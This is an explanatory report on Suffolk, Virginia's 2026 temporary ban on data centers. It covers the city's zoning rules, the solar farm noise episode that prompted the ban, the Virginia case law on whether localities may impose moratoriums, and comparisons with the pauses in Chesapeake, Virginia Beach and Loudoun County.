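# Suffolk, Virginia's Temporary Ban on Data Centers

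## What Suffolk decided

On 21 October 2026 the city council of Suffolk, Virginia, voted 8-0 to ban data centers temporarily. Data centers are buildings that house computer servers and their power and cooling equipment, and the council wants no new ones until the city has rules for them. *Suffolk City Council approves temporary moratorium on data centers* (Davis, 2026) reported that the vote halts applications "until further notice". The council has eight members (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026), so all of them voted for the ban.

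Suffolk's moratorium, or temporary ban, has no reported end date, although moratoriums often run for a fixed number of days or months. When the council took up the idea in June, it intended not to consider any applications until the city's planners had finished their regulations, according to *Suffolk to temporarily ban data centers* (2026), a story by the regional public broadcaster WHRO. The ban is therefore supposed to end when permanent rules exist. How long that takes depends on the planning staff, the council and the planning commission, an appointed body that holds hearings and advises the council on zoning.

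The ban appears to cover data centers of every size. "Any size: big ones, little ones, baby ones," Mayor Mike Duman said in June. Govly's *Suffolk City Council Meeting (6-3-26)* (2026), a machine-made summary of the council's 3 June meeting, is consistent with this. It describes a motion to prohibit data centers "in all zoning districts" until proper regulations exist. Both sources concern what the council asked for in June, four months before it adopted the ban's text, but no later report describes a narrower ban.

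### The reasons the council gave

In June, Duman and Councilmember John Rector, who had called for the pause, talked mostly about timing. Rector did not want a developer's application to leave the city "blindsided" while staff were still writing the rules, WHRO reported. Duman said the pause would let the city settle its own policies first, so that any development would come only after Suffolk had safeguards for the environment, infrastructure, taxpayers and residents' quality of life.

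Duman cited solar farms as an example of what he wanted to avoid. After 2020, solar companies sought rural land across Virginia because the state's Virginia Clean Economy Act required energy providers to move to renewable sources by 2045. Many localities had lax rules at the time. In Suffolk, the Stratford Solar project put its inverters, which convert the panels' current for the grid, close to property lines. The rules then allowed this, and some neighbors had to live with a constant drone before Suffolk tightened its rules in 2025 on noise and setbacks (the minimum distances from equipment or buildings to property lines or neighboring uses).

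The comparison with solar is fair but limited. Solar inverters and data center cooling systems can both hum all day near homes, and companies that build solar projects or data centers before the rules change can usually keep them. But the solar episode doesn't show how strict the new rules should be.

By October, Rector was giving a broader reason for the moratorium. After the vote, *Suffolk approves temporary data center ban* (McNamara, 2026) quoted Rector on the impact that data centers are having on communities across the state and perhaps the country. The story also said the moratorium gives the city time to make sure that projects arrive on terms "agreeable to Suffolk and not to the data center operators". A city without specific rules will struggle to insist on terms, because a developer can pick whichever existing provision suits the project and hold the city to it.

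Suffolk has not decided against the industry. In June, Duman spoke of safeguards for "any future data center development", which leaves open whether there will be any. McNamara (2026) reported in *Suffolk is one step closer to temporarily banning data centers* that when the planning commission took up the proposal in September, Commissioner Johnnie Edwards said the pause was for having a conversation and that the city should not "kick the can down the road and do nothing". In nearby Virginia Beach, by contrast, Mayor Bobby Dyer said in June that he wanted his city to say "hell no" to the larger centers.

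### The city

Suffolk lies in Hampton Roads, a metropolitan area of about 1.8 million people in the southeastern corner of Virginia that also takes in Norfolk, Virginia Beach, Chesapeake and Newport News. It is an independent city, which in Virginia means that it belongs to no county, so its council is the only local legislature with a say over how people use land there. (It has no connection with Suffolk County, New York, where the town of Brookhaven has passed a moratorium of its own.)

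Suffolk is very large and thinly settled for a city. It covers about 399 square miles of land, more than any other city in Virginia, and had 94,324 residents in 2020 and an estimated 104,699 in 2025, or roughly one resident for every two and a half acres. This is because the old city of Suffolk merged in 1974 with Nansemond, which had been a county until 1972, and the new city included the former county's countryside.

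Much of that countryside is still farmland. The city government leases out about 93 acres for farming, according to a council summary by Govly. In August the planning commission approved limits on the acreage available to utility-scale solar, partly to preserve agriculture, according to Govly's *Suffolk Planning Commission Meeting (8-18-26)* (2026). Suburbs and warehouses have spread over other parts of the city, and some residents' groups have opposed the warehouses and challenged them in court, according to WHRO's *Suffolk working on data center regulations* (2026). A developer who needs a big parcel could find one more easily here than in Norfolk, but would quite possibly face organized opposition from neighbors.

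### What a data center does, and how size changes it

Websites, online banking, stored photographs and AI chatbots all run on servers, which are computers that answer requests from other computers. Many companies keep servers in a back room, but a data center houses thousands of them in one building, where they share a high-capacity electrical connection, backup power and fast network lines. The servers run day and night and turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the building needs constant cooling. Fans and chillers make noise, and some cooling systems consume water.

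A hyperscale data center is a very large one, built mainly for cloud computing and AI. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) sets the threshold at 5,000 servers. Others measure by electricity, and a hyperscale center often draws 100 megawatts or more. Local news tends to report floor space because site plans show it. These measures can rank centers differently, since a small building packed with AI hardware can draw more power than a bigger one full of storage. A city that wants to treat large centers differently has to choose which measure to write into its rules.

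The Rockefeller Institute found that complaints about energy, water, noise and air pollution mostly concern hyperscale data centers. WHRO reported much the same about residents' worries in Hampton Roads, which so far has only a few smaller centers. This raises the question of why Suffolk's ban includes the "baby ones" too.

Virginia Beach made finer distinctions between types of data center. In June, its council asked staff to draft a ban on traditional and hyperscale data centers while leaving two other kinds eligible for case-by-case approval, Janney (2026) reported in *Virginia Beach City Council voices support for citywide ban*. These are subsea cable facilities, where transatlantic cables connect to the network on land, and colocation centers, where a building's owner rents space and power to many customers who bring their own servers. Durham County, North Carolina, considered banning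 all data centers but held back, partly over concern that a ban would unduly stifle companies' growth.

There are practical reasons for Suffolk's ban to cover all data centers. The city lacks the definitions it would need to separate one kind from another, and a small center that opened during the drafting could end up somewhere the finished rules would forbid. The drawback is that harmless projects have to wait too, which matters little over a few months but more if the drafting takes longer. The permanent rules may well be more selective. WHRO reported in May that they could treat centers differently according to the resources they need.

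### Districts, by-right uses and permits

Zoning divides a city into districts, such as agricultural, residential, business and manufacturing, and lists what owners may do with land in each. Suffolk's lists and the standards that go with them make up the Unified Development Ordinance (UDO), Chapter 31 of the city code. The ordinance can allow a use in a district, prohibit it, or require the owner to ask the council for approval.

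"Yes" means the use is allowed by right. The owner submits plans, and staff check them against written standards for things like height and setbacks. If the plans comply, staff approve them without a council vote, regardless of how many neighbors object. "Ask the council" means the owner needs a conditional use permit. The council holds a public hearing on that project at that site and may refuse the permit or grant it with conditions.

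Suffolk has used all three answers for wind turbines. The American Planning Association's *Suffolk, VA, Unified Development Ordinance* (2020) describes the rules as of September 2020. An owner could build a small wind facility by right in the agricultural, rural residential, rural estate and general business districts. A large facility in those districts needed a discretionary permit. A utility-scale facility was allowed only in the general business district, and needed a permit even there. A city could likewise vary its rules for data centers by scale and location.

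Conditional use permits give the council considerable discretion, as two decisions at a January 2026 meeting show. According to Govly's *Suffolk City Council Meeting (1-21-26)* (2026), the council refused a permit for live entertainment on North Saratoga Street because of concerns about noise, parking and fit with the neighborhood, although some members supported it, and granted one for a 4.9-megawatt solar facility on Wayville Boulevard. If the ordinance had allowed live entertainment by right at that address, parking concerns could not have blocked it unless the proposal violated a written standard.

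A council can change whether and how a use is allowed on a piece of land in two ways. A zoning text amendment changes the wording of a rule everywhere that rule applies. Suffolk used one in March 2026 to make commercial stables a by-right use in certain districts, according to Govly's *Suffolk City Council Meeting (3-18-26)* (2026). A rezoning moves a particular piece of land from one district to another without changing the wording of the rules.

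These distinctions have mattered for data centers in neighboring Chesapeake. In 2025 its city council rejected a 350,000-square-foot data center near the Etheridge Lakes neighborhood. The council could do so because the developer had asked for a rezoning, which requires a vote, as Virginia Business' *Chesapeake considers stricter data center regulations* (2026) explains. But the city attorney told the council that data centers were a by-right use in office institutional districts and in some business and industrial ones, according to WTKR's *Chesapeake City Council unanimously approves data center zoning ordinance*. A developer with land in one of those districts could have built a data center without a council vote. The council has since moved toward deciding data centers case by case.

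Suffolk's ordinance does not mention data centers. City planners warned that someone could read its warehouse provisions as allowing them. A data center could then go wherever a warehouse can, and the council would have no say where warehouses are a by-right use. The ban prevents that reading while it is in effect.

### What remains unreported

Descriptions of the ban differ on whether Suffolk paused applications or prohibited data centers as a use. Davis wrote of halting applications, and in July News From The States described Suffolk's leaders as "temporarily pausing new applications". But the June motion was for an amendment to the UDO that would prohibit data centers as a use, and in August the planning commission scheduled a hearing on "data center use prohibitions". Prohibition is probably the more exact description, since it follows the city's own steps, and staff could not approve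 a prohibited use anyway.

The difference can affect whether development goes ahead. Chesapeake put a hold on considering data center applications in July 2026, but in August it had to close a zoning loophole that could have let development proceed anyway, WVTF's *Chesapeake moves to restrict data center development, Virginia Beach presses pause* (2026) reported. Whether Virginia law permits either form of pause is a separate question.

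Three of the ban's terms remain unreported. The first is its definition of a data center. A hospital, bank or logistics company may keep a room of servers for its own work, and "any size" could, read literally, include that room. Cleveland, Ohio, avoided this problem by pausing only "standalone, principal-use" projects, according to the City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026). A principal use is the main use of a property, and an accessory use supports it. Suffolk's planners already work with that distinction (the council allowed battery storage as an accessory use in one manufacturing district in March). By May, the planners were working on a definition of data centers as a land use, according to Govly (2026), but it is unknown whether the October ordinance contains one.

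Nobody has reported whether the ban exempts anything. Charlotte, North Carolina, lets developers finish and operate projects it approved before its own moratorium began on 8 June 2026, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Suffolk may not have needed such a clause, since nobody had proposed a data center there as of May, according to WHRO. The city could still have exempted cable facilities or small additions to existing buildings, but nothing in Duman's June remarks suggests that it did.

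The third unknown is the expiry date, if the ordinance has one. Chesapeake chose eight months. Charlotte chose 150 days, which ran to 5 November, and scheduled an October hearing on an extension. Cleveland's pause ran for three months, to 16 October, with a possible extension of up to three more. Suffolk's ordinance may instead end when the city adopts new rules, with a final date in case the drafting stalls. If the ordinance has no end date or condition, the ban will stay in force until the council votes to replace it.

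## Why the city acted before anyone applied

Kevin Wyne, Suffolk's planning director, raised the problem of the warehouse provisions with the council in May, WHRO reported. The ordinance doesn't list data centers, so how easily one could have qualified as a warehouse depends on how city staff must treat unlisted uses.

### Unlisted uses

The UDO lists land uses in a table, with a row for each use and a column for each zoning district. Zoneomics' *Use Regulations*, an online copy of these provisions that includes amendments up to September 2024, has rows for pet cemeteries, flea markets and tattoo parlors but none for data centers.

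Staff must presume that an unlisted use is prohibited, with an exception for uses "materially similar" to one in the table. The zoning administrator, the official who interprets the ordinance, must decide whether a use qualifies. If it does, the rules for the listed use apply to it too, and the administrator records the decision in writing. If nothing in the table is similar enough, the administrator may ask the planning commission to consider adding a row.

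The ordinance gives the administrator a two-part test. The two uses should share a five-digit code in the North American Industry Classification System, the federal government's standard list of industries. The new use should not generate over ten percent more vehicle trips than other uses in the district. A data center would probably fail the first part, since the system lists data centers under information services and warehouses under transportation and storage. It should easily pass the second. The developer of a 350,000-square-foot data center proposed in Chesapeake in 2025 expected to employ only 30 to 50 people there.

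A strict administrator could therefore have refused to treat a data center as a warehouse. But the ordinance provides only that the administrator "may" find two uses similar when they pass both parts, and it doesn't clearly rule out finding them similar on other grounds. A developer could have argued that a big, mostly indoor building full of equipment resembles a warehouse more than any other use in the table. So the planners' warning was reasonable, although the administrator might not have allowed a data center. The city was relying on one official's interpretation, which a rejected developer could have challenged.

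### A 250,000-square-foot example

Suppose that before the ban a company owned land in Suffolk's M-1 (light industrial) district and wanted to build a 250,000-square-foot data center there. It would start by asking the zoning administrator to treat the building as a warehouse. General warehousing is a by-right use in M-1 and in M-2, the heavier industrial district, and the table sets no maximum size for it. (The table does set a threshold for big box stores, which need a conditional use permit above 120,000 square feet.)

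If the administrator agreed, the company would file a site plan, which staff would have to approve if it met the written standards. The council wouldn't vote, and neighbors might not hear about the project until late in the process.

The standards for warehouses would have applied, but they have little to do with data centers. The council adopted them 8-0 on 15 November 2023 because the UDO had no specific standards for warehouses and residents were complaining about noise and trucks, according to the Suffolk News-Herald's *Suffolk City Council greenlights warehouse regulations amendment* (2023). Developers must now file a plan showing which roads their trucks will use to reach an arterial road. For noise, they can choose between a sound barrier and a deeper setback of 60 feet. A data center with few trucks would easily satisfy the routing rule. The barrier, the setback or the UDO's general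 decibel limits might help with the noise of cooling equipment, but none of the reported standards deals with electricity or water.

The 2023 debate also showed how hard it is to tighten the rules for a by-right use. Citizen's Voice, a residents' group, complained that the city had adopted none of the group's recommendations and had weakened the draft for warehouse developers. Wyne replied that staff had done all they could for neighbors of by-right projects without inviting legal challenges. Rector supported the amendment as "much better than nothing", arguing that having nothing had led to the current situation.

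The council might still have had a say over part of the hypothetical project. A large data center may well need an electric transformer station, which requires a conditional use permit in every district unless local, state or federal law exempts it. In the commerce park district, even an indoor warehouse needs a conditional use permit. On farmland, where the table doesn't allow warehouses, the company would have to ask for a rezoning. But a company with a choice of sites would have good reason to pick M-1 or M-2 and avoid both the warehouse permit vote and the rezoning vote.

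Suppose the company instead files after the ban. If the ordinance follows the council's June motion and prohibits data centers in every district, the application would fail. The administrator may look for a similar use only if the UDO doesn't list the proposed one as prohibited, so the company could no longer argue that a data center is like a warehouse. Rezoning wouldn't help, because no district would allow the building. The company would have to persuade the council to change the ordinance before staff could approve the project.

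### What happened with solar farms

Mayor Duman's case for acting early rests on Stratford Solar, a 15-megawatt solar farm on White Marsh Road. Unlike the hypothetical data center, this project needed the council's approval. The council granted it a conditional use permit by a 5-3 vote in August 2018, according to the Suffolk News-Herald's *Council approves third solar farm* (2018). Neighbors asked about hazardous materials, property values and the 50-foot setback, and one of them, Tiffany Alexander, said the project needed a lot more research. The developer's representative relied on studies from Massachusetts and North Carolina because, he said, Virginia had too few solar farms to study.

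The project came back in April 2021 with a smaller, 99-acre footprint. Its new developer, Pine Gate Renewables, needed an amended permit, and two of the three members who had opposed the farm in 2018 now voted for it. Only one person had come to a public meeting about the changes. The Suffolk News-Herald's *Stratford Solar project gets approval* (2021) reported that project officials promised a "quiet neighbor" that would produce less than 50 decibels at 10 yards.

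The farm went online in 2022 with several inverters close to the fence along White Marsh Road. Alexander's family, who live across the road, told the council they could hear the inverters from sunrise to sunset, even indoors with the windows shut. They arranged to spend $11,000 on soundproofing, according to WHRO's *As Suffolk sees growing solar farm footprints, leaders will consider another proposal* (2024). The UDO required 15 to 50 feet of vegetation around a solar farm, but only to screen it from view, not to reduce noise. Duman apologized to the family in November 2024 and said the city had "very little guidelines to go by".

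City staff confirmed the problem, but by then the city could do little except ask the operator, Pine Gate, to reduce the noise. Pine Gate responded by putting hay bales in front of the worst-placed inverter. The city said this made a significant difference, but the Alexanders said they couldn't hear any change. In WTKR's *Suffolk neighbors irritated by solar farm noise*, Pine Gate said the noise lasted only for short periods in the morning and evening.

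Stratford also hurt other solar companies. In December 2024 the council refused a permit for a much smaller solar farm on the same road after residents complained about Stratford's noise, according to the Suffolk News-Herald's *Council strikes down solar farm amid noise concerns* (2025). Councilmember Shelley Butler Barlow had told the applicant that it was suffering from "a bad project that's nearby". Early rules can therefore help developers too, because one badly designed project can turn a council against the next.

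The city tightened its solar rules in stages. In November 2023 the planning commission endorsed setbacks of 150 feet from roads and 100 feet from residential property, and a cap on the farmland open to solar, according to the Suffolk News-Herald's *Amendment on solar energy facilities passed by Suffolk Planning Commission* (2023). By the end of 2024 the city required noise studies before approval and limited solar farms to about 1,600 acres of agricultural land. The stricter noise and setback rules followed in 2025. That spring, Wyne said he wanted to keep inverters off the edges of sites, according to WTKR's *Neighbors' noise complaints over Suffolk solar farm persist*.

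Even the noise limit was hard to get right. Suffolk requires solar farms to stay below 45 decibels at residential property lines within 500 feet of their equipment, and penalizes tonal noise, according to GZA, an engineering consultancy that studied a site there. Sound from a small source drops by roughly six decibels each time the distance doubles, so a single inverter that met Stratford's promise of under 50 decibels at 10 yards would meet the limit at 20 yards. But one neighbor told WTKR that the trouble was "not really a decibel thing" and had more to do with frequency. The penalty for tonal noise addresses that complaint, and a city without experience of inverters might not have included one.

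In February 2023, during a council debate over two solar farms, Duman suggested a similar pause on solar applications "until we get our act together", according to the Suffolk News-Herald's *Developers, farmers debate over solar facilities* (2023). The council approved one of the farms that night. When Duman argued for the data center ban in June 2026, he said Suffolk should learn from its experiences and be "deliberate in our planning rather than reactive".

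Stratford is good evidence that a city should write its standards before it approves anything, but weaker evidence that the council needs to vote on every project. The council voted on Stratford twice and could have set a condition on where the inverters went, but members didn't know enough to ask for one. Suffolk had no specific standards for data centers, and the council may not have had a vote on them either.

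### Demand and resistance in Hampton Roads

Wyne also told the council in May that demand for data centers was moving down the Interstate 95 corridor and had reached the east side of Richmond. WHRO reported that companies want to land more undersea cables on the Hampton Roads coast, and that those cables need data centers. In Chesapeake, contractors were already installing a fiber network in 2025 to attract technology projects (WHRO, 2025).

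The project that Chesapeake's council rejected could have been the region's first major data center. Doug Fuller, a local developer, wanted to build a 350,000-square-foot data center on 22.6 acres in the suburban Great Bridge area. He told the city's planning commission that the electric utility had agreed to supply up to 200 megawatts, twice the level often used to define a hyperscale center. Janney (2025), in *Chesapeake Planning Commission recommends against data center*, reported that the commission received 620 emails against the project and seven in favor. About 50 residents spoke against it at a hearing of more than two hours, and the commission voted 6-1 to recommend rejecting it.

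Fuller said he had contacted communities in Ashburn, in Northern Virginia, and found that residents near data centers there had no significant trouble with noise and had kept their property values. In June 2025 the council refused his request to delay the vote until August and rejected the project 7-0, with one member abstaining because he had worked for the applicant, WTKR reported. The crowd gave the council a standing ovation, according to WHRO (2025).

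Fuller needed that vote because his land was zoned for agriculture. In Virginia Beach, as in Suffolk, a developer with the right site might not have needed a vote. According to WVTF, John Coston, chair of Virginia Beach's planning commission, warned in a May 2026 letter that the zoning rules didn't define data centers and that developers could build them by right in industrial districts.

*Chesapeake City Council rejects massive data center* (Janney, 2025) reports that Fuller was considering other sites after the vote. Nothing suggests he looked at Suffolk. But once Chesapeake had moved to restrict data centers and Virginia Beach had paused them in the summer of 2026, any company still interested in the region had a reason to consider Suffolk, which has more land than either. Suffolk residents have shown, by suing over warehouses, that they will fight large buildings they don't want. If a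 data center had qualified as a by-right use, they would have had no council vote to fight over, and the dispute could easily have ended up in court.

### Is a ban needless when nobody has applied?

Suffolk arguably didn't need a ban. No company had come forward, the UDO already presumed that unlisted uses were prohibited, and the planners were working on permanent rules. The council also took more than four months to go from its request in June to its vote in October, and a company could have filed in that time. Duman's statement in June that the city wouldn't consider data centers might not have stopped a by-right project, because such projects never come before the council.

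Waiting for an application would have been riskier. When Loudoun County, the center of Virginia's data center industry, ended by-right approval in March 2025, it let 24 existing applications continue under the old rules, Virginia Business reported. Suffolk would probably get far fewer, but even one large building in the wrong place could bother its neighbors for decades. A pause before anyone applies also costs companies less, since none has yet spent money on a design that the city then refuses to consider. And the council would be harder to accuse of singling out an applicant if it acted before knowing who would apply.

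Suffolk could have fixed the warehouse problem with a milder change, and this is the better objection to the ban. The city could have added data centers to the use table and required a conditional use permit everywhere, which would have given the council a vote on each project. But the council would then have judged its first data center much as it judged Stratford Solar in 2018, with a developer's assurances and few standards of its own. A temporary ban avoids this if the planners use the time to work out what the standards should be.

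## Whether a Virginia city may impose a moratorium

Virginia's lawyers disagree about whether a locality can impose a moratorium, so it is unclear whether Suffolk's would hold up in court. In July 2026, Loudoun County Attorney Leo Rogers told his board that moratoriums are illegal in Virginia except in narrow circumstances, according to the law firm Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV*. Chesapeake had adopted one the day before. Virginia Beach followed in August, Suffolk in October and Loudoun itself in November.

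People use the word "moratorium" for different legal acts. A locality can refuse to accept developers' plans, postpone its votes, or change what its zoning rules allow. The Supreme Court of Virginia has struck down a refusal to accept plans, treated a temporary zoning ordinance like any other zoning ordinance, and left open whether a council may postpone its votes. Suffolk appears to have changed its zoning rules, which is probably the safest of the three options, though it is not certain to survive a legal challenge.

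### Dillon's Rule and the power to prohibit

Under Dillon's Rule, a Virginia locality has only the powers that the state legislature, the General Assembly, has expressly given it, those that a statute fairly implies, and those it can't function without. Courts read the last two kinds narrowly. In 1968, the state's Supreme Court held that Virginia Beach couldn't charge developers a fee for examining their subdivision plats, the maps that divide land into lots, because no statute authorized it. The General Assembly authorized such fees in 1970.

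In 1969 a commission on revising the state constitution recommended reversing the rule for cities and some counties, but the General Assembly rejected the idea. A Virginia council therefore still has to find a statute that authorizes a moratorium before adopting one. Maryland gives its counties broader authority, known as home rule, and Montgomery County could pause new data center permits for six months by executive order in June 2026, Venable reported.

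For zoning, that statute is section 15.2-2280 of the Virginia Code, which allows any locality to divide its territory into districts and, in each one, to "regulate, restrict, permit, prohibit, and determine" the use of land. Scott Lloyd, a Virginia lawyer and former town councilman, cites this wording in a Royal Examiner opinion piece, *State Code Allows Front Royal and Warren County to Ban Data Centers*. He argues that the power to prohibit covers specific uses, so the legislature doesn't need to name data centers. Lloyd was campaigning for a ban in his own area, but he is probably right on this point, because few zoning rules would be valid if the legislature had to list every kind of building.

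The statute doesn't mention a power to suspend the approval process while a locality writes new rules, and Fairfax County lost a case over that omission in 1975.

### Fairfax County's freeze

Venable doesn't name the decision Rogers had in mind, but it is almost certainly the Supreme Court of Virginia's *Bd. of Sup'rs of Fairfax Cty. v. Horne* (1975). *The recurring quixotic quest for zoning moratoria in Northern Virginia*, by the law firm Bean, Kinney & Korman, cites *Horne* for the same conclusion.

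Fairfax County was rewriting its comprehensive plan and zoning ordinance in the early 1970s. Its board of supervisors feared a "race of diligence" in which landowners would get projects approved before the new rules were ready. On 7 January 1974 the board declared that rapid growth had created emergency conditions and adopted an Interim Development Ordinance without following the usual zoning procedure. For nearly 18 months, until 30 June 1975, the county would not accept site plans, preliminary subdivision plats or special permit applications, or consider zoning changes. In March 1974 the board adopted almost the same ordinance again, following the proper procedure this time.

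Several landowners submitted plans that followed the existing zoning. County officials rejected them solely because of the freeze, and the landowners sued. The evidence at trial was unfavorable to the county. Staff had turned away 45 plans filed after the freeze began but accepted 107 others, under guidelines they had written to avoid unfairness. Although the public had known since February 1973 that a freeze was possible, filings hadn't risen significantly in the 11 months before it took effect.

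The court ruled for the landowners. Because of Dillon's Rule, the county couldn't rely on a general power to protect public welfare, so the justices looked for authority in the planning statutes. The subdivision statutes required prompt action, and a developer whose plat got no answer within 60 days could go to court. The zoning statute expressly allowed temporary zoning of newly annexed land but did not provide for suspending the filing of site plans, an omission the justices thought significant. They wrote that if localities needed such a power, the General Assembly would have to grant it.

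Much of the reasoning depends on the difference between ministerial and legislative acts. Approving a site plan is ministerial, meaning that the official has no discretion once the plan meets the written rules, and a court can order the official to approve it. Adopting a zoning rule is legislative, and courts uphold it as long as its reasonableness is "fairly debatable". Fairfax had told its staff to stop carrying out a duty they owed to owners whose plans complied, without changing what owners could build. Following proper procedure in March didn't make the suspension valid, because the county had no power to suspend approvals.

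The holding in *Horne* covers only site plans and preliminary subdivision plats. The freeze on rezonings and special permits wasn't in dispute, so the court assumed "without deciding" that it was valid. Bean, Kinney & Korman's statement that the court has held zoning moratoriums illegal therefore goes further than the holding.

Rogers's narrow exception wouldn't help Suffolk much. His example was Virginia Beach, which once delayed building permits during a water crisis. Suffolk's council acted because it had no rules for data centers, a reason closer to Fairfax's than to Virginia Beach's.

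### Greene County's temporary zoning

Two years later the same court, the Supreme Court of Virginia, considered a temporary zoning ordinance in *Matthews v. Bd. of Zon. App. of Greene Cty* (1977). The rural county had 5,248 residents in 1970 and no zoning. Subdivisions were spreading, and in March 1974 the county adopted an interim zoning ordinance, to last no more than a year while planners prepared a permanent one. The interim ordinance put all the land outside the county's one town into a single district with one home per two acres. Farms, churches and a few other uses were allowed by right, and everything else needed a special use permit.

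Bennett Matthews wanted to build 348 housing units on 111 acres. Greene County rejected his final plat because the lots were too small, and he argued that *Horne* made the interim ordinance void. The court disagreed because the county had zoned its land rather than suspending its existing rules as Fairfax had done. The county intended the zoning to be temporary, but the court called this "irrelevant" because a board can amend any zoning ordinance whenever it likes. An interim ordinance therefore had to meet the same legal requirements as a permanent one.

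This is the best authority Suffolk has, but Matthews still won his case, on a ground that should worry the city. Greene County's permanent ordinance, adopted in February 1975, created eight districts and allowed shops, industry and smaller lots. The county had barely changed since 1974. The court reasoned that if the county needed eight districts in 1975, one couldn't have been adequate the year before, so the interim ordinance was arbitrary.

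The court also exempted Matthews's subdivision from the county's permanent ordinance, because his land had been unzoned before the interim ordinance and officials would have approved his plat without it. A developer who defeated Suffolk's ban would gain less. The old Unified Development Ordinance would apply again, including its presumption against unlisted uses, so the developer would still have to show that a data center is similar enough to a warehouse.

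### Four pauses compared

Suffolk and three other Virginia localities have paused data centers in 2026, with different legal tools.

| Locality | Legal form | What it stops | What it misses | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffolk | Amendment to the zoning rules, October | Data centers of any size in every district, if the text follows the council's June request | Projects with vested rights, though none is known | No reported end date; meant to last until permanent rules exist |
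| Chesapeake | Council resolution, July | Council decisions on rezonings and conditional use permits | By-right projects, until an August ordinance | Up to eight months, or until the city adopts a policy |
| Virginia Beach | Council resolution, August | New data center applications | Existing facilities, and possibly by-right projects | 12 months, or until an ordinance regulates data centers |
| Loudoun County | Board vote, November | New applications for data centers, and approvals for substations | Probably projects that staff approve without a board vote | 10 or 12 months; reports differ |

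Chesapeake's city council voted 9-0 on 21 July for a resolution that covers only decisions the council makes itself (Guerra, 2026, *Chesapeake Delays Data Center Applications*). The resolution did not apply to by-right projects, so staff still had to approve any site plan that met the standards in districts that allowed data centers. If the council had told staff to stop approving these plans, it would have repeated what Fairfax did in 1974.

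To reach those projects, the council had to change the zoning ordinance. It could have started in July, but it did not adopt a planning commission recommendation to limit future data centers to industrial districts because it wanted more public input, WTKR reported. In August it adopted an ordinance that ended by-right use throughout the city and required a conditional use permit for every data center. The July resolution delayed decisions on those permits, so the two measures together work much like a full pause. In the weeks between them, though, the city had publicly described a gap in its rules but had not closed it.

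City Attorney Catherine Lindley said the city chose an eight-month pause to stay within the state's deadline for deciding applications. Virginia law generally gives a locality up to 12 months to act on an application that needs its discretionary approval. If a company applied on the day of the vote, the council would have to decide by 21 July 2027. The pause would end by 21 March, leaving four months for hearings and a vote. An application filed in April 2026 would be due for a decision in April 2027, only weeks after the pause ended. One filed in February 2026 would come due during the pause, and the council probably could not use its own resolution to justify missing a state deadline.

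The Virginia Beach council's pause lasts 12 months or until the city has an ordinance for data centers, according to WTKR's *Virginia Beach city council approves 12-month moratorium on new data center applications*. If the pause ran the full 12 months, the council would have to decide an application filed on the first day by the day the pause ended, because the state allows only 12 months for a decision.

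By-right projects pose a bigger problem. Planning commissioner Walter Camp had supported a moratorium on the "loophole" that allowed data centers by right on industrial land, according to WTKR. Councilmember Joash Schulman hoped the pause would prevent by-right projects that "hit us by surprise", WVTF reported. But the council adopted the pause before it changed the zoning rules. If the resolution delays only the permits that the council votes on, it doesn't affect by-right projects. If staff also refuse site plans that the zoning allows, the city's situation is close to the one in *Horne*. Virginia Beach could avoid this problem the way Chesapeake did, by amending its ordinance.

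Loudoun County supervisors voted 6-1 on 22 July for Juli Briskman's motion asking staff to prepare a pause on data center applications, site plans and substations, with a legal analysis due on 15 September, according to Venable and W.Media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026). Rogers warned that a pause probably couldn't apply to applications that staff, rather than the board, approve. This follows from *Horne*, where the court protected that kind of approval.

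Most new projects in Loudoun go to the board because the county ended by-right approval in March 2025. The county exempted applications under review on 12 February 2025 if the site was more than 500 feet from residential areas and the plans didn't change substantially (Holland & Knight, 2025). In September 2026, Briskman and a colleague, Laura Tekrony, proposed ending the exemption for 23 unbuilt centers. The board postponed the vote until 6 October and asked the county attorney to review the proposal, because members wanted to avoid lawsuits, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*.

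On 17 November, Loudoun County's board approved a pause on applications. Yurrita (2026), in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, reported that it lasts 10 months. Cornfield (2026), in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, reported that it lasts 12 and also delays approvals for substations. Under the state deadline, a 10-month pause would leave the board two months to decide an application filed at the start, while a 12-month pause would leave none. It is still unclear how the pause affects site plans for the exempted centers.

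Some officials would prefer clear authority from the state. In August, Kenny Boddye, a supervisor in Prince William County, asked state leaders for explicit power to defer decisions on data centers while officials study their effects (Kiser, 2026, *Prince William Supervisor Boddye Seeks Authority to Pause High-Demand Projects*). In November, Roanoke's council added a two-year moratorium to its requests to the legislature (Verrelli, 2026, *Two-year data center moratorium is needed*). A careful official might ask for a statute just to avoid a lawsuit, so these requests don't prove that localities lack the power. Prince William's board took a route that raises fewer legal doubts when it voted unanimously in September to end automatic approvals (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*).

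### Who could still build

Even a perfectly lawful ban can't stop a landowner who has a vested right, which is a protected right to finish a project under the old rules. The Code of Virginia's *§ 15.2-2307. Vested rights not impaired; nonconforming uses* sets a test with three parts, and a landowner who meets all of them is safe from later zoning changes:

1. The landowner has obtained a "significant affirmative governmental act" that allows a specific project and remains in effect.
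2. The landowner has relied on that act in good faith.
3. The landowner has taken on extensive obligations or spent substantial sums in diligent pursuit of the project, relying on the act.

The statute lists seven kinds of act that qualify, including a rezoning for a specific use or density, a use permit with conditions, a variance and an approved site plan. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't include buying land or filing an application. A company that had bought an industrial site in Suffolk and submitted plans on 20 October would probably have had no vested right when the council voted the next day.

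The list includes a zoning administrator's written decision that a specific use is permissible, once the time to appeal or change it has run out. The General Assembly added this item by votes of 92 to 4 and 40 to 0, according to Bean, Kinney & Korman's *Holding the zoning administrator accountable*. Suffolk's ban might not apply to a particular M-1 site if the city's administrator had decided in writing last spring that a data center could go there as a kind of warehouse, and the owner had then ordered equipment relying on that decision, though no such decision is known. Not every letter from a zoning office would qualify. In *Board of Supervisors of Prince George County v. McQueen* (2014), the Supreme Court of Virginia held that a "compliance letter" from the county's zoning administrator didn't, even though a landowner had relied on it.

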